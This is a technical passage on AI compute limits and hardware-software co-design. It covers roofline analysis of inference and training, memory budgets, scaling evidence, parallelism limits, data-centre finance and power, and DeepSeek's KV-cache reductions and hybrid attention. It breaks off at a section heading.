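BERT-Base and GPT-2 have largely the same configuration and need a similar number of FLOP for a given text length, yet GPT-2 took far longer at every length tested. It was slower even than BERT-Large, which needs more FLOP, so ranking the models by FLOP alone would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-2 had to fetch its weights again for every token, which made its memory traffic orders of magnitude higher and its arithmetic intensity correspondingly lower.

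Gholami and colleagues note that the result does not hold for decoders running large batches, or long prompts with short answers (as in summarizing a document). In both cases, most of the work is multiplying matrices by matrices, so the chip reuses each weight many times. The size of the slowdown is also specific to this type of processor. Accelerators have about ten times its peak arithmetic throughput, so at batch size 1 they usually leave an even larger share of their throughput unused.

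### The memory budget of training

A training step processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so memory bandwidth seldom limits its large matrix multiplications. Memory capacity is a stricter constraint because a job that exceeds it does not run.

In mixed-precision training, the chip does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, but the optimizer works in 32 bits. The standard estimate for training with Adam is 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The last column applies this estimate to a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, 671 billion parameters.

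| Item | Bytes per parameter | Total for 671 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 1.3 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 2.7 TB |
| Total | 16 | 10.7 TB |

The master copy is needed because many of the optimizer's adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. It takes as much memory as the smaller weights and gradients save, so the total for weights, gradients and optimizer state is the same as in training entirely in 32 bits. Mixed precision does speed up the arithmetic and shrink the activations.

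At 80 GB per chip, 10.7 TB fills about 134 chips if no chip duplicates another's data. Inference with 8-bit weights would need only nine. Both totals include all 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token.

Activations need additional memory. Janapa Reddi's tool uses a published formula in which a layer takes 34*sbh* bytes with selective recomputation, where *s* is the length of the text, *b* the number of texts and *h* the width of a token's vector. One text of 4,096 tokens at width 8,192 takes 1.1 GB per layer. Without recomputation, attention adds 5*as*²*b* bytes for *a* attention heads, which grows with the square of the text's length. With 64 heads, the layer takes 6.5 GB in total.

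Capacity sets the smallest number of chips that can train the model, and arithmetic determines how long they take. By the 6*ND* rule, 37 billion active parameters require 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion training tokens. At 40% utilization, 134 H100s would need about 48 days per trillion tokens. A developer who wants to train on many trillions of tokens within a few months therefore needs far more than 134 chips to finish the arithmetic in time.

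### How close real systems come to the estimates

Times calculated from datasheet figures are lower bounds, because real systems run below peak. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak FLOP/s. Janapa Reddi puts sustained memory bandwidth at 70–85% of peak, which raises the 20.9 ms in the decode example to between 25 and 30 ms. Scheduling, imperfect kernels and waiting between GPUs slow whole systems further. In Llama 70B benchmarks cited by *Inference Arithmetic*, systems achieved 20–50% of theoretical peak throughput.

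Janapa Reddi's tool accounts for such losses with an efficiency factor, the share of peak speed that a job sustains. He compares its results with seven published figures and reports agreement within 7%. This overstates the tool's accuracy, because he chooses the factor separately for each kind of job: 0.19 for the image model ResNet-50, 0.42 for Meta's Llama 3 and 0.47 for Google's PaLM. For Llama 3, trained on 16,384 H100s, the tool predicts a utilization of 39.1%, within Meta's reported range of 38–43%. The tool calculates only part of that result, a factor of 0.93 for losses between chips, and multiplies it by 0.42, which he chose to match Meta's reported efficiency.

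Two other comparisons were almost certain to succeed. One multiplies the published energy use of GPT-3's training by the carbon intensity of the American grid and gets the published emissions. The other applies a formula for the best model size to Chinchilla, whose developers derived the formula. The ResNet-50 result agrees only in order of magnitude.

For Llama-2-70B inference on two H100s, with 16-bit weights and one user, the roofline estimate is 20.9 ms per token for reading the weights, while published measurements range from 40 to 50 ms. The tool estimates 43 ms after adding time for the cache, synchronization and scheduling. The roofline estimate alone was too low by about a factor of two, but it was right that memory bandwidth is the limit.

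Janapa Reddi argues that the purpose of such a model is to identify which resource runs out first, and that it can still do this when its predicted times are off by 20%. The argument is convincing for decode with one user, because the memory and arithmetic times differ by a factor of about 300. Near the balance point, however, where the two times are similar, a twofold error can easily lead to the wrong answer, and only a measurement will show which resource is the limit.

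### A test for each limit

Capacity is the first limit to check, because the others matter only if the job fits. An engineer can then calculate how long the job would take if each resource were the only constraint, identify the resource with the longest time, and check the result on the running system.

| Limit | Calculation | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | Weights, cache, activations and optimizer data exceed the chip's memory | Peak memory use is near the total, and a slightly larger batch fails |
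| Arithmetic | FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s is the longest time | Sustained FLOP/s is close to the achievable peak, and doubling the batch doubles the step time |
| Memory bandwidth | Bytes from memory ÷ bandwidth is the longest time | Memory traffic is close to its peak while FLOP/s is low |
| Network bandwidth | Bytes sent ÷ link bandwidth is the longest time | Chips wait for large transfers, and the links are close to their peak |
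| Latency | Number of sequential operations × fixed delay of each is the longest time | No resource is near its peak, and a timeline shows many short gaps |

Intensity can also be measured. Slides from ATPESC (2026), a training programme in supercomputing, define it as sustained FLOP/s divided by sustained bytes per second to and from main memory. A profiler can read both from counters on the chip. The result can differ greatly from an estimate based on the bytes a program requests, because caches serve some requests and the hardware fetches some data in advance.

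If a job runs well below its roofline, the software may be at fault. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) calculates that a consumer graphics card with 1,008 GB/s of memory bandwidth needs at least 14.1 ms per token to read 14.2 GB of weights, so a program that takes much longer deserves investigation. Williams and colleagues drew lower "ceilings" under the roof to show how much performance is lost when each optimization is missing. On the older AMD processor, memory bandwidth fell from 15 to 2.7 GB/s without prefetching and careful placement of data.

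Another test is to change one resource and see whether the time changes. Janapa Reddi simulates this for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on NVIDIA's A100. Ten percent more memory bandwidth shortens a decode step by 8.8%, while ten percent more peak FLOP/s has no effect, because the simulation counts only the longer of the arithmetic and memory times. On a real GPU, an engineer can lower the processor's clock speed without changing the memory's, and if decode hardly slows down, arithmetic was not the limit.

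Chips can often compute while data travels, so the network should be judged by how much time communication adds to a step. In Janapa Reddi's estimate for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 H100s, exchanging the gradients takes 689 ms in a step with 8.3 seconds of computation. If 85% of the exchange happens during the backward pass, it adds only 103 ms, or 1.2%.

Latency is easy to miss because it does not appear on the roofline. In a simulated run of ResNet-50 on an H100, a batch of 8 images is already past the balance point, so the method classifies the job as limited by arithmetic. But utilization is only 6%, because the fixed overhead of starting each operation takes up most of the time. At a batch of 256, utilization reaches 40%.

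The small, frequent messages that Ma and Patterson describe cause the same problem when decode is split across several chips. When eight H100s split every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, reading the weights takes 2.6 ms per token. But the chips must also combine their results twice in each of 80 layers, or 160 times per token. For one user, each result is a vector of about 16 kB, which crosses an NVLink connection in less than 40 nanoseconds. If starting and synchronizing each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.6 ms per token, and doubling the links' bandwidth would barely reduce that time.

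## Meeting the gap with more chips

The simplest way to close the gap is to buy more chips and run them in parallel. If computation largely determines how good a model is, and the chips on sale are good enough, a developer with money has little reason to redesign the whole system.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first. In each field, general methods based on search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper, and so overtook those programs. Sutton's argument is against hand-coded knowledge of the task and doesn't cover the design of hardware. One of his examples is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the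 world chess champion in 1997 and ran its search on chips made specially for chess.

### How much of frontier performance comes from compute

The best statistical evidence for scale comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression is

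ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log₁₀ *C* + period + developer + residual,

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing and *C* is training compute, calculated as 6*ND*. The period term captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer term captures a company's own methods, its "secret sauce", and the residual captures whatever is peculiar to one model.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer about 14%. Compute matters more at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 on the regression's logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79. In the data, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, so compute contributes 2.9, more than the entire rise. Shared progress adds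 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while a residual of −1.3 offsets the excess. By this method, compute accounts for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's.

The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the compute of the largest known run on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute contributes at most 2.2. The 0.79 may also be too high for frontier models. Among the larger half of the models from ten major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47. Using both lower figures cuts compute's contribution to about 1.3, or half the rise. That is probably too low, because overestimating the compute of the largest models also lowers the estimated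 gain from a tenfold increase. Compute is still the largest single contributor, but its share could be from about half to nearly 90%.

Methods matter more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues also exclude reasoning models, which use extra computation on each answer, from their main analysis. When the ten excluded models are added, frontier progress appears less dependent on scale.

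The regression takes each model's compute as given, so it does not fully measure the contribution of co-design. If a developer doubles the FLOP it gets per dollar by designing its chip and training method together, it can train with twice the compute for the same money, and the resulting improvement is counted as an effect of scale.

Developers have also stopped putting every extra chip into one larger run. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The AI news site Transformer points out in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*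 (2026) estimates that final runs take less than 30% of research compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Extra chips are easier to use for experiments than for a single run because experiments can run side by side on separate groups of chips.

If better methods come from experiments, more chips also speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model on this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In it, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. Under OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, so it would fail if AI systems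 could find better methods without more chips.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together these factors give

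1.6 × 1.6 × 1.4 = 3.6,

which falls short of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Several things probably fill the difference. The largest company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, faster than the full group, which includes government machines. Utilization rose by about 1.1 times a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI has data, and some developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Others trained across several clusters at once, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports for GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's own breakdown attributes 40% of the growth to the number of chips among the ten largest models at any time, and 48% among the five largest.

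The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has recently grown even faster. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early commits to chips and methods that soon become outdated. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at an exponential rate *g*, and that a run uses whatever is available when it starts. If the run has to end on a fixed date and lasts *L* years, its effective compute is proportional to

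*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without the annual factor of 1.4, fivefold growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

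### Four ways to split a training run

Extra chips speed up a run only if each has enough arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide the work. The table applies the paper's formulas to a model with 100 blocks, each containing two matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 weights, for a total of 121 billion parameters. The model processes 4 million tokens per step, and each row splits the work eight ways. The last row assumes that every block has eight experts, each with two matrices of that size.

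| Form | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | Numbers received per step, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and an eighth of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | An eighth of every matrix | Partial results, in every block | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | An eighth of the blocks | Token vectors, where one chip's blocks end and the next chip's begin | 0.7 trillion |
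| Expert parallelism | An eighth of the experts | Token vectors, between blocks | 8.5 trillion |

In data parallelism, every chip needs the sum of all the chips' gradients before it can adjust its weights. Each chip receives about two numbers per parameter, one while the partial sums accumulate and one when the finished sum comes back. This traffic is the same for any batch size, so a large batch spreads it over more arithmetic. But a gradient is an average over the tokens in the batch, and once that average is precise enough, more tokens barely help. In the standard approximation, a step at the "critical batch size" achieves half the improvement that an infinite batch would, and doubling the batch raises this only to two thirds.

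In tensor parallelism, chips multiply the same tokens by different parts of a matrix and must combine their results before the next multiplication. When the number of chips *N* is large, splitting a matrix along both dimensions cuts each chip's arithmetic by a factor of *N* but its traffic by only √*N*, so the speed of the links becomes the limit. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, a server of eight H100s needs a block of about 26,400 by 26,400 weights for its arithmetic to take as long as its traffic with other servers. Each matrix in the example is smaller than that, so splitting it across servers isn't worthwhile. Tensor parallelism works best among chips that share fast links.

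Pipeline parallelism needs little traffic but leaves chips idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. Engineers reduce the idle time by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, the idle share is

(*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*).

Sixteen pipeline stages are idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% of the time with 64. However, dividing the same batch into more microbatches makes each one smaller, so each chip processes fewer tokens every time it reads its weights. A newer schedule fills the idle time by calculating weight gradients, which no other stage needs. With *p* stages, it can eliminate the idle time using 2*p* − 1 microbatches, but it takes about twice the memory.

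Expert parallelism loses efficiency when each expert receives too few tokens to keep its chip busy, or when one expert receives so many that the others sit idle until it finishes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume perfectly even loads and one expert per token. Many models use several experts per token, which makes routing tokens across servers a separate design problem.

Large runs combine all four forms of parallelism. To minimize total traffic for a large dense model, the numbers of data-parallel copies and pipeline stages should each grow with the fourth root of the number of chips, and the number of tensor-parallel pieces per matrix should grow with the square root. With 16 times as many chips, a developer would double the copies and the stages and split each matrix into four times as many pieces.

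### How large a run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put these costs into a simulator that searches for the fastest way to train a model of a given size within three months. It assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. In the simulation, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, and larger models have more layers. The simulated chips never fail, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

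For dense models on H100s, utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold is 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models on H100s and 3 × 10²⁸ for dense models on the older A100. The H100 server has about three times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor but only twice the network bandwidth, so its chips start waiting for data at a smaller scale. A developer can still train larger models beyond this point, but each additional chip contributes less.

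The upper limit comes from latency. One step must pass through every block forwards and backwards, with two matrix multiplications each way, and no number of chips can make these happen at the same time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication. Half of that is the shortest time they measured on an A100, and the rest is for the network. With 100 blocks, a step takes at least

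4 × 100 × 9 µs = 3.6 ms.

A three-month run can then take about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The 6*ND* rule puts the training compute at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A larger run could not finish in three months with any number of chips.

Both limits depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so modest errors in the assumptions shift them a lot. DeepSeek's researchers found that the best batch size grows with about the cube root of training compute instead of the sixth root. With their rule, utilization in the simulation drops at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic, but the five-order-of-magnitude difference makes batch size the largest uncertainty in their forecast.

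The lower limit is about 40 times Grok 4's training compute, and the latency wall is about 40,000 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach them in 2.3 and 6.6 years. It could reach the lower limit sooner, because leading developers keep their training compute secret and there may already be a run larger than the largest known one. Newer hardware raises that limit, because NVIDIA's current racks join 72 GPUs with NVLink, while the simulated servers joined eight.

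Cost becomes a problem at a similar scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over $1 trillion at the H100 rental prices of September 2024. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ would cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

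### Finance, power and memory in late 2026

A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate. Frontier developers cannot pay for many of these out of revenue, but they have been able to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and $15.2 billion is for five data centres, whose rent Google supports. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees the largest portion of the TPU debt, which carries 5.75% interest. The portion without a guarantee carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid after the guaranteed ones.

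Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information, a technology news outlet, calls capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out computing capacity. Both could be right, because Anthropic has two rich suppliers that profit from its growth, and smaller companies may have no such guarantor.

Borrowing can only postpone the problem of sustaining this growth in spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years their compute can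 grow faster than the world's if they take a larger share. If theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Power and building time are more immediate constraints. The largest site in November 2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to be the main constraint. The record power capacity for a single site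 has recently doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace it would reach 9 GW in mid-2029, a year earlier than Pilz and colleagues projected. Besides land, a developer needs a large grid connection, permits, equipment and a construction crew. Anthropic's five data centres belong to several developers, partly so that they can be built in parallel.

Chip makers also face shortages of parts. Limited supplies of memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins HBM to the processor, held back AI chip production in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's supply of each by value, but only 12% of advanced processor dies. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in June 2026 American trade groups for carmakers, medical device manufacturers and other industries asked the Trump administration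 to address the memory shortage.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The ranges around the two figures overlap if every component price is at an extreme, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. The growth in spending is clearer. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

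### Which limits co-design could ease

Co-design could probably help most with memory. A model that has a smaller cache, or that works with lower-precision numbers, needs less HBM for the same work. At the cost shares of late 2025, halving the memory on each chip would cut component costs by nearly a third. The same supply of HBM would also equip twice as many chips, although packaging might then limit production.

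Saving power matters because enlarging a site's grid connection takes so long. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading systems' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Changing models and software to move less data would add to that gain.

Co-design could also raise the data-movement limits. Halving the number of layers, or doubling the batch size that training tolerates, would quadruple the largest efficient run. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a network's shape has little effect on its error suggests models could be somewhat shallower, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how far this can go. Hardware changes also work better together. In the simulation for dense models, cutting all latencies tenfold raises the limit on efficient runs fivefold, and linking every GPU at NVLink speed raises it 20-fold. Doing both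 raises it 2,500-fold, because when only one bottleneck is relieved, the other soon becomes the limit.

Co-design can reduce the number of data centres needed for a given amount of AI work, but it cannot make them open sooner, because chip and model designers do not control lending, permits or construction.

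## Designing attention and decoding to save memory traffic

Model designers can relieve the memory limit directly, because they decide how many bytes each token adds to the KV cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that DeepSeek released in September 2026, states that the part of the model's cache that grows with the text is 1/437 the size per token of the same part in DeepSeek's first model.

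### From separate keys to a shared latent vector

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Besides the key and the value, a head computes a query for every token. It compares the newest token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values *v*:

output = Σₛ softmax(*q* · *k*ₛ / √*d*) *v*ₛ,

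where *s* runs over the tokens and *d* is the number of dimensions of a key. Only the keys and values go into the cache, so its size per token is

layers × key-value heads × dimensions × 2 × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Faster kernels such as FlashAttention reduce other memory traffic in attention but leave the cache the same size.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 128 query heads of 128 dimensions. If every head had its own keys and values in 16-bit numbers, each token would take up 8.3 MB. Meta used grouped-query attention instead, in which 16 query heads share one key and one value. That leaves eight key-value heads:

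126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 516 KB.

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention. Each layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that compresses it to a "latent" vector of 512 numbers, from which other matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all the heads. The cache holds only the latent vector and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position:

61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70 KB.

The factor for separate keys and values drops out because one latent vector supplies both. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, present this compression as a response to memory capacity growing more slowly than models. The compression matrix is trained along with the model's other weights.

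Rebuilding every key at every step would waste the saving, but the chip can avoid it. If *U* is the matrix that turns a latent vector *c* into a head's key, then

*q* · (*Uc*) = (*U*ᵀ*q*) · *c*.

The chip transforms the one new query instead of all the old keys and compares it directly with the latent vectors. The same method works for the values.

Both methods also raise the arithmetic intensity of attention, because several heads use each number the chip reads. When each head has its own 16-bit keys and values, attention performs about 1 FLOP per byte of cache. Llama's grouping raises this to about 16, and DeepSeek-V3, in which all 128 heads use the same latent vector, reaches about 240. The H100's balance point for 16-bit arithmetic is 296 FLOPs per byte, so latent attention uses much of the arithmetic capacity that decode normally leaves idle.

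At a million tokens, far more than either model was built for, one conversation's cache would take up 516 GB in Llama 3.1 405B and 70 GB in DeepSeek-V3. Llama's cache would fill more than six H100s, while DeepSeek's would fit on one but leave almost no room for weights.

### Compressed and sparse attention in DeepSeek-V4

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller but still stores one per token in every layer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an update of V3, added sparse attention. A small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. *KARA* (2026) points out that sparse attention typically reduces computation without shrinking the cache. In V3.2 the cache grew to 86 KB per token because the indexer stores its own keys.

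V4 also shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the network.

In compressed sparse attention, the layer computes a 512-number vector for each token that serves as both key and value. It then merges these vectors 4 to 1. Each merged entry is a weighted average over eight neighbouring tokens, with weights that depend on their content, and a new entry starts every four tokens, so consecutive entries overlap. The indexer scores each merged entry *s* for the current token as

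*I*ₛ = Σₕ *w*ₕ max(0, *q*ₕ · *k*ₛ),

where *h* runs over the indexer's own small heads and *w*ₕ is the weight of each. In V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, the main attention then uses only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.

Heavily compressed attention merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry and skips the selection step. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to use all of them.

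Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. Each token can draw only on merged entries whose blocks are already complete, because other entries could include later tokens that the model has to predict. The uncompressed window supplies the recent tokens that this rule leaves out, which usually matter most for predicting the next one.

The team behind vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, worked out the cache size for V4-Pro's 61 layers. In 16-bit numbers an entry takes 1,024 bytes, and an indexer key takes 256. A sparse layer therefore stores (1,024 + 256) / 4 = 320 bytes per token and a heavily compressed layer 1,024 / 128 = 8. With 30 layers of the first kind and 31 of the second, the total is

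30 × 320 + 31 × 8 = 9,848 bytes per token,

or 11% of V3.2's. DeepSeek itself reports 10% of the cache and 27% of the FLOP per token at a million tokens. The FLOP figure is an estimate that counts operations in 8-bit equivalents, so cheaper number formats contribute to it. It also applies only to very long texts. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion, so for short texts it needs more arithmetic per token.

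V4-Pro reads only part of this cache at each step. At a million tokens, a sparse layer reads about 1 MB of selected entries. It would also read 64 MB of indexer keys, because the indexer has to score all 250,000 entries, but DeepSeek cuts this to roughly a quarter by storing the keys in 4 bits.

V4.1-Flash addresses the same problem by sharing work between layers. Of its 40 layers, the first two use only the window, four write long-range entries, and the other 34 reuse those entries. Three of the four writing layers merge every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth writes one entry per token, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token. An entry and its indexer key take 356 bytes in 4-bit numbers, which gives 890 bytes per token. In the second half of the network, one layer's indexer scans the whole text and picks at most 16,384 candidates, and later indexers search only those.

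The second half also computes its long-range keys and values from the first half's output. Nearly all of a prompt's tokens can therefore skip the second half, so the model uses 8 billion active parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. This suits AI agents, which read long tool outputs and write comparatively little.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
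| Llama 3.1 405B with separate keys and values for each head | 8.3 MB | 8.3 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86 KB | 86 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8 KB | 9.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

The table's figures are for 16-bit storage, except for V4.1-Flash, and leave out the fixed-size windows. vLLM stores V4's cache in 8 and 4 bits, which roughly halves its size.

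### Getting more than one token from each step

Multi-token prediction can produce two tokens per user, instead of one, from a single read of the weights and cache. DeepSeek-V3 has an extra one-layer module that predicts the token after next. In the following step, the main model processes this predicted token in parallel with the token before it. If the main model chooses the same token, the step produces two tokens. Otherwise, the system discards the prediction and still has one correct token.

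If the main model accepts a share *a* of the guesses, a step yields 1 + *a* tokens on average. Zhao and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 80–90% in production, which limits the speedup to 1.8–1.9 times. They measured 1.8 times, so checking a guess takes hardly any extra time.

However, the method slightly reduces total throughput. When a chip serves enough users to be limited by arithmetic, each rejected guess uses computation that could have gone to another user's token. In V4.1-Flash, a drafting module therefore guesses five tokens at once and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each one. A scheduler uses these estimates and the current load to decide how many to check.

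The gain also depends on the serving software. In LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, V4-Pro produced about 2.5 tokens per step on SGLang, LMSYS's own competitor to vLLM, when guessing three tokens ahead. The same model produced 1.19 on a rival open-source program, probably because that program's drafting code was not fully working. LMSYS ran the comparison on the day of the model's release, so the gap may have closed since.

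### Linear-attention and state-space hybrids

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Without the softmax, the output of a head is a plain sum that can be rearranged:

Σₛ (*q* · *k*ₛ) *v*ₛ = (Σₛ *v*ₛ*k*ₛᵀ) *q*.

The sum in brackets on the right is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The layer adds each new token to this matrix and can then discard the token's key and value. State-space models such as Mamba-2 also keep a state of fixed size, in which older content fades.

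Purely linear models struggle to recall details from far back in a text. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) attributes this to their fixed-size state, which cannot keep an unlimited number of facts apart. Most developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports three linear layers for every full-attention layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, and nine state-space layers for every full-attention layer in IBM's Granite-4.0-H 1B.

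Hybrids can match full attention in quality. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which introduced the Ring-linear models, fitted curves of training error against compute for several ratios. The hybrids had lower error than the pure softmax model throughout, and a ratio of 7 to 1 did well at large compute budgets. But average training error is a weak test of recall, because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them.

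*Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers are good at using stored knowledge and very short contexts, but recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. Linear layers learn such recall so much more slowly that even far longer training is unlikely to let them replace attention over long texts. However, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers of a hybrid model compute the query that the full-attention layers then use to find the right passage, so designers need to consider how the linear layers affect retrieval.

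The remaining full-attention layers still have a cache that grows with every token. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that these layers take up most of the decode time at long contexts and determine how many users a system can serve at once. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has 16 full-attention layers out of 64.

By a rough calculation, a hybrid that used V3's latent attention in one layer out of eight would store about 8.8 KB per token, close to V4-Pro's 9.8 KB. At a million tokens, the hybrid would have to read all 8.8 GB at each step, while V4-Pro would read about 2.2 GB with everything in 16 bits, and less with its 4-bit indexer. A hybrid therefore does about as well on storage with a simpler design. V4's advantage is lower memory traffic, which comes from sparse selection, and a hybrid's full-attention layers could also use sparse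 selection.

### Measured losses in quality

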